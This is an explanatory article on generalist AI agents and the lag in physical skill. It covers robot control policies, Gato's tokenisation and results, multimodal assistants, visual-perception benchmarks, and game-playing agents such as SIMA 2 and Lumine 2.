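# Generalist AI agents beyond text and the lag in physical skill

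## Background: generalist agents, robot control and the claim that AI is narrow

A generalist agent is one trained model that performs many kinds of task, often with several kinds of input or in several kinds of body. The same network might answer a question about a photograph, play a video game and move a robot arm. This approach is recent. Kadam and Parsa note in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that roboticists have historically trained a separate model for each robot, task and setting.

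Generalist agents reason and describe pictures far better than they handle objects. Some people have concluded from this gap that general intelligence needs a body, and others that AI is still a narrow technology, however well it talks. Judging either conclusion requires knowing something about how a robot turns a picture into a movement and how it learns to do so.

### The loop from camera to gripper

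Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. A camera photographs the table, and sensors in the arm measure each joint's angle and how wide the gripper is open. Roboticists call this sensing of the robot's own state proprioception. The picture, sensor readings and instruction together make up the observation. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observation into its next action, such as moving four centimetres toward the cup with the gripper open. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy runs again. A simple job like this can take dozens of rounds, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026).

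Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]. Here t is the time, Iₜ is the camera images, ℓₜ is the instruction and qₜ is the robot's own state. The vertical bar means "given", so π assigns a probability to each possible action Aₜ given the observation oₜ. Probabilities help because a task often has several good solutions. If a bottle stands in front of the cup, the arm can go around it on the left or the right, but a policy that averaged the two routes would knock the bottle over.

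The action Aₜ usually covers more than one movement. Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements produced in one step. Large networks need chunks because they are slow. Kadam and Parsa put the usual rate at a few runs per second, while a robot often receives tens or hundreds of commands each second. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the largest version of RT-2, a robot-control model Google announced in 2023, managed only one to three commands per second.

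Action chunks keep the arm moving smoothly, but the policy receives no new image while a chunk is running. If somebody nudges the cup halfway through a one-second chunk, the gripper misses it. Engineers call control closed-loop when new observations correct every step, and open-loop when the robot carries out a plan without checking. A policy that works in chunks is between the two.

### Joints, grippers and simulators

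A robot arm's end effector is the gripper or hand at its end. *GeoAware-VLA* (2025), a paper on robot control, describes one movement of the end effector with seven numbers: three for the shift in position, three for the rotation, and one for the gripper setting. The first six cover every way a rigid object can move.

The degrees of freedom of a robot or hand are the independent ways it can move. NVIDIA's beginner course *LeRobot* lists six for the SO-101, a cheap arm that hobbyists can use at home. A second arm doubles the count, and a hand with several jointed fingers adds many more. The controller has to set each one, in coordination with all the others, at every moment of the task.

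A policy can set the angle of each joint directly. It can also pick a target for the gripper and leave the joint angles to a geometric calculation called inverse kinematics. The second method makes it easier to move a policy between embodiments (robot bodies with their own joints, sensors and hands), because "five centimetres to the left" means the same thing on any arm. The new arm may still have a different reach, cameras and fingers.

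Researchers test policies on real robots and in simulators, which are programs that compute how the arm and the cup would move. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they relied mainly on a simulator in September 2026 because real trials are slow and hard to scale up, and because some unsafe movements damaged equipment in their own hardware tests. Their simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, has 42 tasks with 50 attempts at each, or 2,100 attempts per model. This let them compare one model with 40 published policies, which would be difficult to do on one physical robot.

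Simulators only approximate friction, contact and the bending of soft objects. A simulated success rate is good evidence about which of two policies does better at the simulated tasks, but weaker evidence about what either would do in a real kitchen. Kadam and Parsa review cases in which models with nearly perfect benchmark scores failed after slight changes to the scene.

### Tokens, transformers and two stages of training

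Many robot policies now start from a transformer, the same kind of network that chatbots use. Google introduced the design in 2017. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each of which can stand for a piece of text, an image or an action. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, based on how relevant each earlier token is. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Repeating this many times produces a paragraph.

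The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the tokens stand for, so the same procedure can produce a movement. Lee gives an example of RT-2's output: "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number is a flag for whether the task continues. The next three set where the gripper should go, the three after that set its angle, and the last sets how far it opens. The robot moves a few inches, then the model receives a new image with the same request and outputs eight more numbers.

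Training such a model takes two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a huge, general body of data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained network further on a smaller set of examples of a particular job. Google made RT-2 by fine-tuning a model already trained on pictures and text. The robot data took 17 months to gather. According to Lee, workers in three test kitchens steered 13 robots by remote control (teleoperation) through more than 130,000 small tasks, such as opening drawers and picking things up.

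The method appealed to roboticists because pretraining on web data can teach a model what a cup looks like and that cups belong upright. Somebody still has to record the joint angles and gripper positions needed to lift one, since the web doesn't contain them.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

The kitchen recordings are data for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction task. Each training example consists of an observation o, an instruction l and the action a that the expert took. Training searches for the policy parameters θ that make the expert's actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π_θ(a | o, l) over all recorded steps. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) points out that the method is attractive because nobody has to specify good behaviour by hand.

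A well-known flaw of learning from demonstrations is that they cover only the situations a competent person gets into. If a robot arm drifts two centimetres off course on its way to a shelf, its camera shows a view that appears in few demonstrations or none. Its next movement is then less accurate, and the error grows. Researchers call this distributional shift. In one remedy, DAgger, they run the policy, ask an expert what the policy should have done in the situations it reached, and train it on the answers.

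Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot tries something and receives a reward based on the result, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The difficulty is in designing the reward. Giving one point when a cup is standing on the shelf is a clear rule, but an untrained arm will almost never earn the point by chance, so it has little to learn from. A reward for lifting the cup higher gives earlier feedback, but it might teach the arm to hold the cup in the air and never put it down. Trial and error on a real robot can also damage objects, which is one reason much of it happens in simulators.

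Developers often combine the two methods. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a 2025 method that trains a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts and expert corrections. RECAP scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better than expected it turned out, so the robot can also learn from failed attempts. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's throughput and cut failures by roughly half.

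### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers noticed the gap between reasoning and physical skill long before these methods existed. The best-known description comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox is that machines have had more trouble with things people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, than with things people find difficult.

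Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, two other pioneers of AI, made similar observations in the same decade. Moravec's sentence is about perceiving and moving around, but roboticists apply the paradox just as readily to hands. The paradox describes a pattern in what researchers had managed to build by the 1980s, but doesn't explain it. The proposed explanations range from evolution to the problems that researchers chose to work on, and they are still disputed.

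### The claim that no intelligence is general

Some sceptics think the idea of general intelligence is a mistake, for people as much as for machines. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published in April 2017 in The Technium, on his website. He wrote, "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs". Kelly pictures a large space of possible minds in which human minds occupy one corner, shaped by what our species needed to survive. The minds of squirrels, which remember where they left several thousand acorns, are elsewhere in that space. He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

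François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, reached a similar view in an essay the same year. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a rebuttal from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes him at length. Chollet wrote that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human "in the problem of being human". He also argued that intelligence is tied to the body and surroundings it develops in, and he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem.

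Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, made the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that we don't notice what we are bad at because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Their example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. They recommend building specialized systems, and think a single system that had to predict protein structures and fold laundry would be unlikely to match a specialist at either.

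Critics answer that this standard for "general" is impossibly high. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

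MIRI uses coin flips to argue against the appeal to the theorem. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts with no information about the coin, but within a couple of hundred flips it predicts the 73% coin about as well as the fixed rule does, and it also adapts to coins with any other bias. A person is more flexible still and will spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. As the theorem requires, none of the three wins on every conceivable sequence, but each handles more of the sequences that an orderly world produces than the one before. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, and the theorem doesn't show that people or machines have little of it.

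Among the sceptics, Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox as evidence that walking feels simple to humans only because we are specialists in it. The more popular argument applies the paradox to machines, saying that a system that can explain contract law but cannot reliably put a cup on a shelf seems to have mastered one region of human ability and little beyond it. The question of whether AI is narrow reopened when OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Zhang and colleagues soon found that the model could steer simulated robot arms with no robot-specific fine-tuning and outrank all 40 published policies, though it was still poor at precise work. In November, a pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot learning, likewise found a capable planner whose physical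 execution trailed that of policies trained for the robot.

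## One network for text, images and actions: Gato and multimodal assistants

Gato is a transformer that DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, released in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent*, the paper that introduced it, describes one network that could use the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The context determined whether its next output was text, a button press or a motor command. Gato remains the clearest example of how token prediction, the method behind language models, can extend to everything an agent does.

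### Turning everything into one sequence

DeepMind needed a rule for converting each kind of data into tokens.

| Data | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 | Whole numbers from 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, row by row | One vector per square |
| Button presses and other discrete values | None needed beyond listing them in order | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
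| Joint angles and other continuous values | Compressed, then sorted into 1,024 bins | Whole numbers from 32,000 to 33,023 |

The transformer handles every token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Gato looks up the vector for each numbered token in a table that it learned during training. A small additional network computes the vector for each image square from its pixels. Button presses share their token numbers with some word fragments, so only the surrounding tokens distinguish the two.

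Continuous values take the most work because a joint angle can be any number at all. Gato first compresses them with a formula of a type that telephone engineers developed for speech, called mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 · 256 + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. The formula compresses values between −256 and 256 into the range from −1 to 1 and gives small values far more room than large ones. Readings between 0 and 1 make up only 1/256 of the positive range but get about 233 of its 512 bins. Without the compression, equal bins would lump nearly all ordinary joint angles together. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip this step.

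### One robot time step, encoded

Suppose the arm from the earlier example is moving a cup to a shelf. It has seven joints, and its camera takes a 64 × 64 pixel picture. Gato's rules put the observation first, then a separator token, then the action. The parts of the observation go in alphabetical order by name, so "camera" comes before "joints".

1. The picture divides into a grid of four by four squares, which gives 16 tokens.
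2. The joint angles give seven tokens. If the first angle is 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees), the formula turns it into 0.472. Gato divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 0, and 0.472 falls into bin 753. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,753.
3. The separator is one token.
4. The action gives seven tokens, one for each of the numbers that describe a gripper movement. A shift of 0.3, where 1 is the largest the arm allows, falls into bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.

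The whole step takes 31 tokens. To move the arm, a program reverses the arithmetic and turns token 32,665 into a shift of about 0.2998. The rounding error is at most about a thousandth, so the bins do little to make a robot clumsy. RT-2 later sorted its movements into bins in much the same way.

According to DeepMind's announcement (2022), Gato produces each action one token at a time and can draw on only the last 1,024 tokens. In the cup example, those tokens cover 33 time steps, or less than two seconds at 20 commands per second, so Gato chooses each action without any record of what the arm did before that.

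### Which tokens count, and how Gato picks a task

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. Gato's loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here b runs over the sequences in a training batch and l over the positions in each sequence. The last term is the probability that the network, with parameters θ, gave to the token that came next. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or part of an action, and 0 otherwise.

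In the cup example, training penalises Gato only for errors in the seven action tokens, not for failing to predict the next picture or joint angles. This is large-scale behaviour cloning, and it did little to teach Gato how the world responds to an action. Most of the experts Gato imitated were AI agents that had learned one task, or one family of tasks, by reinforcement learning.

Those 31 tokens don't specify the task, though. An arm in front of three blocks could be meant to stack the red one on the blue one or the blue one on the green one. DeepMind solved this by adding a prompt to the front of a quarter of the training sequences. Each prompt was an excerpt from another attempt at the same task, and half of them came from the end of the attempt, where the finished result was visible. After training, an operator could give Gato a task by putting a successful demonstration at the start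 of the sequence, and Gato would continue in the same way.

### What Gato could do

Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, less than one per cent of GPT-3's total. DeepMind kept it small so that it could run fast enough to control a robot in real time. The training data covered 604 tasks, nearly all of them games, simulated control problems and robot work.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 control tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the expert that supplied the examples. That is broad competence, but half of an expert's score is a low bar. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that Gato performed worse than specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 games. When DeepMind trained the same kind of network on Atari alone, it did so at 44. Training only on Atari gave the specialist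 an advantage, but the result is no evidence that captions and robot data made Gato a better player.

In the block-stacking test, a real robot arm had to place a red object on a blue one and ignore a green one. DeepMind tested Gato on five sets of oddly shaped objects that were not in its training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts on average, from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest. An earlier policy built only for stacking succeeded in 49%. In 2022, a generalist could therefore match a specialist at a physical task, although both failed about half the time.

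### Holding many skills versus sharing them

Gato showed that one set of parameters can hold hundreds of skills without the skills destroying one another. That doesn't mean the skills help one another. A network could store Atari and block stacking side by side, as a disk stores two programs, without either skill improving the other.

To test whether skills carry over to new tasks, DeepMind left four out of training: balancing a pole on a cart, doing a simulated assembly job, collecting apples in a 3D maze, and playing Atari boxing. It then fine-tuned four versions of the network on demonstrations of each new task. One version had trained on all the other data, one only on data from the same family of tasks, and one only on text and images, while one had no prior training. If skills do carry over, the first version should learn fastest.

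According to the survey, the generalist usually beat the version trained for the particular task, but it lost at boxing, where both did far worse than another boxing specialist. The survey concludes that Gato could "sometimes" transfer what it had learned. It also notes that Gato needed fine-tuning for unfamiliar tasks, because a sequence of 1,024 tokens is too short to teach a new skill by example.

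A second experiment on the real arm gave a stronger result. After DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on a few hundred demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded about 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Earlier training clearly helped, but it had included stacking red on blue with the same arm. The experiment therefore shows that practising one kind of stacking helps with another, but it doesn't show that training on Atari or conversation helped.

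One forum reader took *A Generalist Agent* to show that anybody who can build specialist agents for hundreds of tasks can now merge them into one model without much trouble. That is a fair description, but sceptics were unimpressed because somebody still has to build the specialists first. DeepMind's next step, *RoboCat* (2023), reduced this work but did not eliminate it. Researchers used Gato's training procedure to train an agent on 253 manipulation tasks, and fine-tuned it on new real-world tasks using 100 to 1,000 teleoperated demonstrations for each. The agent could then generate more practice data for the next round of training.

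### How assistants take in pictures, sound and video

Gato was poor at conversation, even by the standards of 2022. Developers took the opposite approach with today's multimodal assistants (chatbots that also handle images, sound or video). They began with a strong language model and looked for ways to connect a camera and a microphone to it.

The least expensive way to add images to a language model is to attach an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, is a simple example. Its encoder came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The encoder produced 256 vectors for a picture. A small connecting layer converted them into the same form as the vectors for words, and the language model processed them along with the user's question. The researchers first trained only the connecting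 layer, then trained it together with the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged throughout.

Captions seldom record how many mugs are on a table or which one is furthest left, so training an encoder on captions does little to make it preserve such details. If the encoder drops them, the language model cannot recover them, and its answers about them may be guesses.

Early voice assistants lost information in a similar way. Before May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode was a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The transcript left out tone of voice, background noise and often who was speaking. With GPT-4 as the middle model, the average delay was 5.4 seconds. OpenAI then replaced the chain with GPT-4o, one network trained on text, images and sound together. The average delay fell to about a third of a second, and the model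 could respond to the sound of a voice as well as the words.

Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023 and described them as multimodal from the start of training. A model trained this way may still use encoders, but the network learns from all the kinds of data together, so a wrong answer about a picture can lead to adjustments in how the model processes pictures. Gato had already learned this way, on a far smaller scale.

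Video usually reaches a model as a series of still pictures plus a soundtrack. The Gemini models of 2024 took one frame per second by default and used 258 tokens for each, or about 930,000 tokens for an hour of video. This rate is adequate for summarising a lecture, but if a cup tips over and somebody catches it between two frames, the model gets no record of it.

Output has also begun to move from separate models into the main one. In 2023, ChatGPT drew pictures by writing a description and passing it to DALL·E 3, a separate diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Meta's Chameleon (2024) produced pictures itself, representing each as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 image tokens, and a decoder turned them into pixels. OpenAI gave GPT-4o its own image output in March 2025. Speech can work the same way, with tokens that stand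 for short slices of sound. For video, developers in 2024 still relied mainly on separate diffusion models such as OpenAI's Sora.

Multimodal assistants became much better than Gato at everything it was trained to do except controlling a body, because the web contains hardly any motor commands.

### How reliably current models read pictures

To guide a robot, a model must first be able to get simple facts from a camera image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November, provides the best recent evidence on this ability. The paper tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

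The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes the variations as changes to the wording, objects or layout that keep the logic the same. For the main score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts.

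The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Faisal lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

If Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, a model with its 97.8% success rate per answer would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The real figure is much higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Yet when Kelly and colleagues required only one success in repeated attempts, the top five models scored 100%. These models can therefore answer even the troublesome questions correctly, but they don't do so every time.

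Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the best models, so the exam isn't evidence that people are more accurate. Faisal also reports that a question could serve as the original of a family only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Most errors would be expected on questions with pictures, since these make up 316 of the 544, but the models still went wrong roughly twice as often on a question with a picture as on one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This is likely because longer reasoning cannot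 restore a detail that the model failed to extract from the image.

Errors about position are the most worrying kind for robotics, because a gripper has to go to a particular place. But on the exam a model gives one answer to one picture, while a robot gets a new image after each movement or chunk of movements and has a chance to correct itself.

Models have had much more trouble with questions that require a careful search of the whole picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores show what models could do before September 2026.

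The choice of questions also affects the result. Humanity's First Exam included an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the best models probably score higher than 97.8% on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in the same month, avoids this problem by confirming that people can solve its questions and not selecting them by how models perform. Its 2,876 visual questions range from reading text to tracking objects, and the models tested still showed consistent weaknesses.

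## Agents that play many video games through one interface

Video games can supply large amounts of the action data that the web lacks, because a computer can record what a player sees on the screen along with every key press and mouse movement. Thousands of games also share nearly the same controls, so one agent can try them all. This made games the main test of whether a single model can act in many different worlds.

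*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper on a game-playing model, argues for having agents play through the mouse and keyboard. Many earlier agents relied on game-specific actions, such as "craft axe", so engineers had to write a new list of actions and new connecting software for each game. The Game-TARS model uses only three basic actions: moving the mouse by a distance (dx, dy), clicking a button and pressing keys. These work unchanged in a flat puzzle game, a 3D world or a spreadsheet. The drawback is that the agent has to do more itself. To craft an axe, for example, it must open a menu, find the right icon and click on it.

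### Learning from recorded play

For years researchers usually trained a separate network for each game. In 2022 a Google team trained one transformer on recordings of 41 Atari games, and it played them at close to human level overall. But an Atari joystick allows only 18 actions, far fewer than a keyboard and mouse.

Training agents to play modern games takes more data, and most recorded play is on video sites, which don't show which keys the player pressed. In 2022, OpenAI addressed this for Minecraft by paying people to play while a program logged their key presses, then training a network on these recordings to infer key presses from video. It ran that network on about 70,000 hours of online footage and trained a second network to play by copying the inferred actions.

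In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one network to play with a gamepad, using 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, according to the project page. The results provide some evidence that skills in one network help one another, a question Gato had left open. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on a game it had never seen, it succeeded up to 52% more often than a network trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.

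### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) learned from gameplay paired with instructions, so that it could do what a user asked rather than just copy players. The 2024 version could follow hundreds of simple commands, such as "Go to the campfire", in a range of 3D games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reported early signs that skills carried over between games, though there were still many tasks SIMA could not do. It also could not reply to a user, and it could handle only the vocabulary in its training annotations.

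Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, a successor to SIMA built on a Gemini model, on 13 November 2025 (*SIMA 2*, 2025). According to the technical paper, also called *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives the game's picture, an instruction and a short history of what it has seen and written, but no hidden information such as the coordinates of objects. Gato had special tokens for motor commands, but SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, along with any private reasoning and any reply to the user. A program converts the actions into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. When a user told it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

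Most of the training data came from people. In one arrangement, a "setter" watched the game and gave live instructions to a "solver" at the controls. This produces better examples than asking players to describe their actions afterwards, because the instructions caused the actions. The recordings didn't include the players' thoughts, so a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good examples. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

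DeepMind mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay so that the model would keep its general abilities. Its scores still fell relative to the original model, by 8% on a coding benchmark, 15% on a mathematics benchmark and 20% on a set of hard science questions. The paper calls the losses in mathematics and science modest, but the drop in science is noticeable.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

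SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. It succeeded at tasks in these environments about twice as often as the first SIMA and almost as often as experienced human players. Combat remained a weakness. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually requires creeping up from downwind and then striking quickly.

DeepMind kept several worlds out of training to see how the agent would cope with new scenery, menus and rules.

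| Held-out world | What it is | What SIMA 2 did |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA | A Viking survival game from 2024 | Found a campfire and used unfamiliar menus |
| Minecraft | 50 kinds of mining, crafting and combat task | Completed tasks of 26 kinds, against 2 for the first SIMA |
| The Gunk | A story-driven adventure with a handheld suction tool | Got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions |
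| Genie 3 | Photorealistic scenes generated by a neural network | Walked to named objects and places |

DeepMind also recruited people who played video games but had never tried ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed roughly 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. *SIMA 2* concludes that the agent's first attempts were approaching this level. Comparing later attempts would have been unfair because people learned a game's rules within two or three tasks. The percentages therefore don't measure how quickly people learn, which is a large human advantage.

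Without the gameplay training, the small Gemini model that became SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The paper concludes that competent action doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images, and that developers have to train it explicitly. Results from September 2026 have weakened this conclusion, though it was reasonable in 2025.

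### Practice in games and generated worlds

SIMA 2 can also learn from its own play. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable from the current position, such as gathering berries, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. DeepMind then trains the agent on the scored attempts and repeats the cycle.

DeepMind first tried this on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. A Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and these scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. In a more independent check, a person directed the agent through the game's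 sequence of tools and buildings. The version that had practised on tasks chosen by Gemini got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

A commercial game offers only one world to practise in. Genie 3, a world model, can create new scenes from written descriptions and predict what the player will see after each key press. DeepMind had SIMA 2 practise in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it in generated natural scenes. Scores on the practice tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and the agent also improved on most of the tests in natural scenes. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something. A world model learns how scenes look as they change, so a falling cup can look convincing without falling correctly.

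Developers can instead have an AI write a game as a program. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Roblox games and, for each one, a scripted "teacher" that could play it. Recordings of the teachers playing then served as training data for models that turn images and instructions into actions. These games look much simpler than Genie 3's worlds, but their rules are explicit, so a program can check whether the teacher won.

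### Long games and the help a harness gives

General-purpose language models have also played games, usually with more help. In 2025 developers used Pokémon to test long-term planning, and it suited slow models because players can take as long as they like over each move. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. Its harness, the software that connects the model to the game, read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory and let the model call on helper copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. A second run, with the finalized harness, took about 406 hours.

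An agent's win is harder to interpret when the agent has more help. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week in September 2026. Jev only had to choose from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark from April, isolates the effect of the controls by having the same model play the same game twice. In one Mario example, the model pressed raw keys in one attempt and used higher-level named actions in the other, so the difference between the attempts came from the interface alone.

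Three results from late 2026 stand out, and each used a different interface.

| Agent | Game | Information received | Means of acting | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Portal | Screenshots and the player's position | Batches of inputs while the game was unpaused | About 24 hours, including pauses |
| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents (October) | Minecraft | Game data from a software library | Programs the agents wrote | 27 hours 14 minutes |
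| Lumine 2 (December) | Cyberpunk 2077 | Screen pixels only | Keyboard and mouse in real time | 23.7 hours |

Portal is a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens linked doorways in walls and floors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run cost $571. The experimenter, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze, paused the game whenever the model was thinking. According to InternetUA's *Результат за добу. ШІ-модель GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI пройшла гру Portal* (2026), the model used its game tools 3,336 times, and a video without the thinking pauses lasts about two hours. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a proper test of AI ability. Even so, a general-purpose model completed a whole 3D game, which would have been hard to predict from Gemini's 7.0% the year before. The SIMA tasks ran against the clock, so the Portal run doesn't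 show whether such a model could keep up in real time.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that had one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, and no assigned roles. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, about once every three minutes. They reached the dragon's realm halfway through the run, then spent another 13 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal it. The run is strong evidence of planning and teamwork over more than a day, but weak evidence about seeing or steering, because the agents acted through Mineflayer, a library for programming Minecraft bots.

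Programs can also make up for a language model's slow thinking. With *AutoPILOT* (2026), a harness from November, the model writes small controllers that play while the game runs. In one set of real-time tests, the controllers played alone 55.5% of the time, and for another 40.3% the model was thinking while nothing controlled the game.

Lumine 2 comes closest to playing as a person does. The first Lumine (2025) trained in the role-playing game Genshin Impact, then played the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, with no further training. Lumine 2 (Zou, 2026) trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. It finished the main stories of Cyberpunk 2077 and Marvel's Spider-Man 2, and completed a Cyberpunk expansion that was not in its training data. An expansion shares much with its parent game, so progress in new games, such as Phantom Blade Zero, is a harder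 test of generality.

The open AI agent Lumine 2 finished the story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, compared with about 27.3 hours for the average player (Faisal, 2026, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*). Faisal adds that the developers published no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so it isn't clear how reliably Lumine 2 can repeat its wins. The agent reads the screen five times a second and remembers the last 24 seconds in detail, plus a sparser record of several minutes. Zou found that its recurring failures came from problems with memory and with learning during play, and that low-level control was no longer the main obstacle.

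### What a key press hides

That finding applies to keyboard and mouse control. When a player holds down W, the character walks, and the game's code moves the legs and keeps the body upright. When the player presses E near a cup, many games put the cup in the character's hand or inventory, so the player doesn't have to choose a grip or keep the cup from slipping. A humanoid robot doing the same job has to coordinate dozens of joints as its weight shifts, then squeeze hard enough to hold the cup without breaking it.

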